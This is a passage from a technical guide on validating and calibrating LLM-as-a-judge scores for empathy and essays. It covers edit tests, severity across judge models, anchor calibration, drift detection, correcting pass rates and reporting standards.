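Deleting the reflection also shortens the reply. A judge that gives longer replies higher scores would lower the score after the deletion, and the drop would look like a response to the missing understanding. The replacement sentence has the same number of words as the original, so length can't cause the drop.

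These expected scores apply only to this question. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that a change of formatting may be irrelevant to a faithfulness score but relevant to a professionalism score. Similarly, added sympathy could raise a warmth score without changing a reflection score, because the rating guide in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) gives "I feel really sad for you" full marks for emotional reaction but scores reflection separately. The size of a change also depends on the scale. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses a version of EPITOME's question about understanding in which paraphrasing the person's experience earns the top score of 2, so replacing the only paraphrase with general sympathy should lower the score from 2 to 0.

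The first row of the table is the most debatable. The codebook in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) supports it, because it classifies "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" as sympathy and requires more for empathy. But people may find stock phrases comforting. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave GPT-4 Turbo's replies to people seeking support an average empathy score of 4.18, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. If a score is supposed to predict how supported someone feels, the developer should ask recipients whether the extra sentence helps and base the expected score on their answers.

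Length-only edits are hard to write. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds but dropped both because their readers disagreed so often about whether the claim had changed. Their S of 0.945 therefore does not cover length. Some early padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. In the empathy test, the extra words go into the advice because the judge is told in the question to ignore that part. The shortened version matters as much as the long one, because *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) found that model-based ratings may undervalue very short counselling replies, even where a brief acknowledgement is appropriate.

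People should confirm that each edit has its expected effect before the judge scores it. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, ran the closest existing test, using 16 pairs of equally warm replies. Only one reply in each pair named the person's specific experience. A small classifier trained on EPITOME ratings scored that reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Six volunteers compared eight pairs written to differ in understanding and did no better, choosing the intended reply in 21 of 47 judgements. Either understanding is hard to recognise or one researcher's idea of it didn't match the volunteers'. A judge's failure on such pairs therefore wouldn't show that it was worse than these volunteers. The classifier isn't a judge model, and nobody appears to have published the full test for a judge model.

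A developer who wants hundreds of edits can have a model draft them. Ludwick and Hsiao's system generates edits from a description of the score. A panel of models then checks whether each edit fits the purpose of the score, whether the new text makes the intended change, and whether the expected effect still applies. For faithfulness, the resulting tests ranked 11 judges in much the same order as a human-labelled benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.85). Empathy was not among the five qualities they tested, so people still need to check edits drafted for it.

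Damaging one quality will often change the scores for others too. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) tested a scoring model with five outputs by damaging one quality of the answers at a time. The matching score always fell the most, but making answers less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86. Some of the drop in compliance may be legitimate, since a muddled answer can fail to do what the user asked.

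The developer should also score each original reply twice, to learn how often the score changes when the text stays the same. Chen and colleagues' definition of R counts a change in either direction, so a higher empathy score after the reflection is removed would count in the judge's favor. This test should count only changes in the expected direction. Suppose the score falls for 80 of 100 replies after the deletion, for 30 after the replacement of equal length, and for 10 when the judge scores the same text again. The fairer comparison is between 30 and 10, because the replacement doesn't shorten the reply. The loss of understanding lowers the score for only about 20 more replies than chance variation would, and most of the judge's apparent sensitivity to the deletion comes from the missing words.

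## Calibrating, monitoring and reporting the scores

A judge model that responds to the right edits can still score everything too low or too high. *Severity* is a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than others, and leniency is the opposite. Two judges can correlate equally well with human ratings and still give almost every reply different scores, because adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation.

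### Twelve judges, one set of essays

In August 2026 Sunkavalli measured how large these differences are in the essay audit already cited for its halo results. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The audit covered 2,377 school essays: 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays, each rated by two trained people. Twelve judge models from four companies scored each Brazilian essay three times, and eleven of them did the same with the English essays.

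On the Brazilian essays, every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores differed by as much as 219 points. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | −101 |
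| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | −137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

A developer choosing by correlation would see no reason to prefer any of these judges, yet a student could get 650 from one and about 430 from another. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so the zero point is uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point spread, which compares the judges with each other.

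Trained human raters differ much less in severity than judge models do. On the English essays, the two raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the highest and lowest judges' averages was 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would be expected to spread further than two people, but the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times as variable when measured by standard deviation, which allows for the difference in group size.

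Severity also varied with essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern comes from errors in the human scores, because the essays people scored highest include some they overrated, which an accurate judge would also score lower. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last.

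### What essays can tell a developer about empathy

Essay scoring is a useful test case for empathy scoring because neither has an answer key and both require a rater to match a text to written descriptions of quality. Essay scoring also uses trained raters, whose differences show how much severity normally varies from rater to rater.

Neither the size nor the direction of a judge's severity transfers from one task to another. Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human reference on the Brazilian essays, whereas the four judges in MentalAlign-70k scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. Severity didn't transfer even between the two sets of essays. Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 were at opposite extremes on the Brazilian essays, but both scored the English essays about 18% to 19% of the score range below the human raters. Sunkavalli also limited the judges to very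 short outputs, so unlike many empathy judges, they couldn't write out their reasoning before scoring.

The prompt also affects how harshly judges score. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a reply encouraging a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole rulebook. Adding a criterion to a prompt may therefore change how strictly a judge applies the others.

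The choice of judge model matters even when the rubric is the same. Apollo Research (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged failures in AI coding sessions, a very different task, more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus did.

### Calibrating with anchor items

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of human-rated items that a team uses to calibrate a judge and to detect changes in it. The simplest calibration subtracts the judge's average error on the anchors from every new score. For example, if the judge scores the anchors 0.6 points below the human raters on average, the team adds 0.6 to each new score.

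*Linear equating* also corrects a judge that uses too narrow or too wide a part of the scale:

calibrated score = h̄ + (s_h / s_j)(x − j̄)

Here x is the judge's new score, h̄ and j̄ are the human and judge averages on the anchors, and s_h and s_j are their standard deviations. Suppose the human ratings average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new score of 3.7 becomes 4.3 if the team only adds the difference in averages, but it becomes 3.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.8 with linear equating.

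Sunkavalli tested these methods on Brazilian essays that were not used for calibration. The errors below are root mean squared errors, averaged over the judges. Neither these tests nor the audit's other tests of remedies were part of the pre-registered plan.

| Calibration | Anchor essays | Error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Difference in averages | 10 | 167 |
| Difference in averages | 30 | 162 |
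| Difference in averages | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors gave nearly all the improvement that a hundred did. Percentile matching, the most flexible of the three methods, did worst because it fitted chance patterns in the anchor set. The data are not enough to tell whether linear equating or the simpler correction works better.

The remaining error is large because severity is only part of a judge's error. Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 points and an average difference of 189. Removing that difference entirely would still leave √(243² − 189²) = 153 points of disagreement about particular essays, some of which comes from errors in the human scores.

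Calibration matters most at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting the judge's average with 100 anchors reduced these wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified 26% of the essays. The improvement was unusually large because Nova Lite was the harshest of the cheap judges, so a developer shouldn't expect a similar one from a judge that is already close to the human average.

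A team can estimate how many anchors it needs from the spread of the judge's errors. If the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√30 ≈ 0.18 points with 30 anchors and 0.10 points with 100.

The anchors should be a random sample of the replies that the judge will score, with extra examples of rare kinds if necessary. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), the judge in use had a kappa of 0.42 with human labels on 200 randomly chosen questions, but only 0.04 on 234 cases chosen because the judge had flagged them. The low figure was almost inevitable, because a rater who gives every case the same verdict has a kappa of zero. Flagged cases are useful for learning why a judge raises false alarms, but they can't show how well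 it separates good answers from bad ones.

### When the judge changes

Replacing a judge with a newer version changes its severity. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
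| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see scores fall by 133 points even if the essays were equally good. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, though any single calibration could be off by up to about 13 points. Score changes between models went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't predict the next change from the last.

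Newer judge models aren't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found no significant change in accuracy in any of its nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases. An upgrade may therefore require recalibration without improving accuracy.

One way to detect a change without much scoring is to have the old and new versions score the same anchors and test whether the average difference is zero. In Sunkavalli's resampling experiments, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point Opus change, needed about 100 essays because the difference between two versions' scores on one essay had a standard deviation of at least 47 points. With 20 essays, the standard error was at least 47/√20 = 10.5 points, so a 19-point change was less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error could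 be as low as 4.7 points.

This check needs no new human ratings, but the team must have saved the old version's scores, because the vendor may withdraw the model. Requests to Sonnet 4 began failing during Sunkavalli's audit. In four of the five cases, the update changed agreement with people as well as severity, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. Monitoring agreement would therefore catch many changes too, but it requires more essays and doesn't show whether the new judge is harsher or more lenient.

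Fixed anchors can't reveal a problem with new kinds of content. Netflix uses a judge model to check AI-written explanations of its recommendations. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), people re-rate about 300 of these explanations a week, and Netflix adjusts the judge if its verdicts have drifted from theirs. If the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, a sample of 300 measures that rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, so one week's sample would clearly show a fall to 80% but not a fall to 88%.

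### Why asking again doesn't make a score more accurate

Averaging repeated calls reduces random variation but not bias, and the improvement may be small. In the essay audit, nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two calls.

Variation between calls was a small part of the total error. Its variance was about 1,877 for a typical judge, or 626 after averaging three calls. Sonnet 4.6's squared error with three calls was 243² = 59,049. If its calls varied by the typical amount, averaging unlimited calls would reduce its error only from 243 to √(59,049 − 626) ≈ 242 points. Lowering the temperature to zero would have removed between 38% and all of the variation, depending on the judge, without repeated calls.

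Repeated votes have the same weakness, because a judge that misreads an answer once usually misreads it again. If the votes were independent, five votes from a judge that is right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 84% of the time. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes from Qwen3 models. On a set of difficult comparisons, the smallest of these models was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

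A judge can be very repeatable because it follows an irrelevant rule. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that two in practical use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but also a severe bias related to the order of the answers.

### Correcting a pass rate

Many teams report a pass rate instead of an average score, such as the share of replies that respond adequately to a user's feelings. To correct it, a team needs the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of truly good replies that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of truly bad replies that it fails. (This is not the sensitivity R of the edit test.) A judge's observed pass rate p consists of good replies it rightly passes and bad replies it wrongly passes:

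p = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

where π is the true pass rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge passes 70% of replies and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. Out of 1,000 replies, 545 are good and the judge passes 518 of them. It also passes 182 of the 455 bad ones, for a total of 700.

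Real judges can be worse than this. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a test at the National University of Singapore in which 14 judges recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would give a pass rate of 92% to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and 88% to one that is right 60% of the time, reducing a 20-point gap to about four points.

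A strict judge's scores need to be corrected upward. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47% of supported citations and accepted about 2% of unsupported ones, so if it accepted 40% of a set of citations, the share actually supported would be about 75%.

The same Singapore project compared correcting judges' bias with combining their votes. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a statistical model of each judge's bias, fitted to five human-labelled datasets, reduced the largest error in estimates of a system's quality to 1.2%. The best combination of votes from 14 models had about twice that error, so having some human labels helped more here than adding judges.

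The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge uses the same prompt as in the calibration, and that its error rates are the same for the new replies as for the labelled ones. The last assumption is the most fragile, because a new chatbot may make subtler mistakes than the old one, and the judge will miss more of them. An impossible result is a warning sign that an assumption may not hold. In the example, the judge passes 40% of bad replies, so an observed pass rate of 35% would give a negative corrected rate.

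### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Its approximate standard error is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where n is the number of replies the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies with human labels. The table applies the formula to the same example.

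| Replies scored by the judge | Good replies labelled | Bad replies labelled | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 44% to 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 46% to 64% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 47% to 62% |

A team that ignored the judge's errors would report 70%, with an interval of 67% to 73% that doesn't include the corrected rate. Scoring a million replies would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because most of it comes from the calibration set. Labelling 300 more bad replies would reduce it more, because specificity is the less certain of the two rates.

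*Prediction-powered inference* avoids carrying error rates over from older data. The team takes a random sample of the new replies, has people rate them, and uses the sample to correct the judge's average for all the new replies:

estimate = judge's average on all replies + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge's average is 4.2 over 10,000 replies, and people score a random 100 of them 0.5 points lower on average than the judge does. The corrected estimate is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 1/√100 = 0.10. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, using those 100 ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.15, so adding the judge's scores makes 100 human ratings as informative as 225. But if the judge's scores are mostly noise, the differences vary more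 than the human ratings do, and the simple version of the method gives a less precise estimate than the human ratings alone. The method also needs new human ratings for every chatbot the team assesses, because it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are constant.

### Is a gap of 0.2 points real?

Suppose a new chatbot averages 0.2 points more than the old one for empathy. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and each chatbot has 100 independent replies. The standard error of the difference is

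√(1.5²/100 + 1.5²/100) = 0.21

The gap is smaller than one standard error. The 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.62, so the new chatbot could be the less empathetic one. The developer would need about 880 replies per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 at the usual significance level.

Giving both chatbots the same messages makes the comparison more precise, because some messages lead to high scores whichever chatbot replies. If their scores for the same message correlate at 0.6, the standard error falls to √(2 × 1.5² × (1 − 0.6)/100) = 0.13, but a gap of 0.2 is still not convincing.

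The 100 replies also have to be independent. Scoring each of 20 replies five times doesn't produce 100 independent scores, and neither does collecting ten replies to each of ten messages. In the second case, if the scores of replies to the same message correlate at 0.3, the effective sample size is only 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27. For this reason, Zhu calculated intervals by resampling whole questions, not individual answers.

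A larger sample can't fix a judge that happens to like the new chatbot's style, so the developer should have anchors from both chatbots.

### Rare failures at MagicSchool

False alarms become the main problem when a judge screens for something rare. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 replies encourage someone to stop a prescribed medicine. A judge that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies will raise about 48 correct flags and 498 false ones. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, would be only 9%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would still raise precision to only 32%.

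*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. Its judge models look for faults such as unsafe advice, excessive praise or false claims, and analysts read what they flag. Over six months, the judges raised 140,000 flags in 2.5 million checks, and a second judge model found no problem in 94% of the flagged cases. The paper also reports that a vendor's upgrade of the judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and staff spent time establishing that the products hadn't become worse.

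The team made three changes to 21 of its judges. It chose a model for each fault separately. It rewrote many rubrics so that only clear or pervasive faults count. For most faults, it also began to run the same judge up to five times and to raise a flag only if every run found the fault. On a test set of 2,482 invented cases, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
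| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Repeated calls are useful here because many of the false flags were not reproducible. If a harmless reply has an independent 5% chance of a flag in each run, the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 8,000. Repeated runs don't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. The rule also misses more real faults. A judge that catches a real fault 90% of the time in a single run would catch it in all three independent runs only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a queue that guides product changes, but say it would be wrong for a system that screens messages as students see them.

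To check that the new versions of the judges still caught serious faults, the team wrote 570 unmistakable examples, and the judges caught all of them. For the faults with only 12 examples, a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The examples also don't show how many moderate faults the judges miss.

Precision probably did improve, but the size of the gain is less certain than the figures suggest. People checked all 88 later flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the 4,002 earlier ones, and those rules may have discarded correct flags. The team also tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them. The Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends adjusting the prompt until the judge matches human labels and then testing it on new inputs.

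Part of the improvement also came from changing what the judge was asked to flag. Flags for shallow responses fell from 54.7% of cases to 0.1% after the team told the judge to ignore debatable and isolated instances, so many responses may still be shallow by the old definition. Ignoring isolated instances would be dangerous for some faults, since a single sentence encouraging someone to stop an antidepressant is enough to do harm.

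### Audit guidance and reporting

Google published guidance on auditing judge models in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the guidance has three parts: checking whether the judge scores the same output consistently each time, comparing its scores with those of human experts using statistics that correct for chance, and using more than one judge. The last part includes giving each criterion to a separate judge and running at least two different models on the same output.

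Comparing the judge's scores with experts' scores is essential. Consistency checks can't detect whether a judge is too severe, and a 200-point disagreement between two models doesn't reveal which is closer to human judgement. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal deterioration without immediate human review. This works if only one model changes, but it misses any bias that both share. Chance-corrected agreement doesn't measure severity either, so a team should also calculate the average difference between the judge's and the experts' scores.

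*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) offers the most complete reporting list so far, with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the judge's development, its final set-up and its evaluation. Some questions come before any measurement, such as whether anyone should score the concept at all, what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. Others concern what harm wrong scores could cause and who will maintain or retire the judge.

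Few teams will answer all 45 questions for a routine test. The most important are those a reader needs to interpret or repeat the score: what it measures, who validated the criteria, which model and version the team used and when, the full prompt, how the team calculated the final score, and which alternatives it tried first. None of the questions directly covers severity, the direction of errors or a confidence interval, so a team should report these too. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, both overall and for each checklist item.

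*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also recommends reporting the share of outputs that the software could read and what happened to the rest. In one of its own experiments, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and nobody had logged how often this happened. Unreadable outputs may not be a random sample. Zhu lost 30 of 210 answers because of them, and all 30 came from three questions.

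The table shows how a short report on the empathy score could look, with invented figures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | How well a reply responds to the feelings in the message, from 0 to 3, ignoring advice; 2 or more is a pass |
| Judge | Exact model version, dates of use, temperature and full prompt |
| Human standard | Three trained counsellors, 200 randomly chosen replies, weighted kappa of 0.62 between pairs |
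| Development | Best of four prompts on 100 of those replies, tested on the other 100 |
| Severity | 0.3 points more lenient than the counsellors (95% interval 0.15 to 0.45) |
| Errors at the pass mark | Passes 40% of replies that the counsellors fail, and fails 5% of those they pass |
| Result | 70% observed pass rate, about 55% after correction, with its interval |
| Unreadable outputs | 12 of 1,000, left out of the pass rate |
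| Monitoring | 100 anchors scored again every month and before any change of model or prompt |
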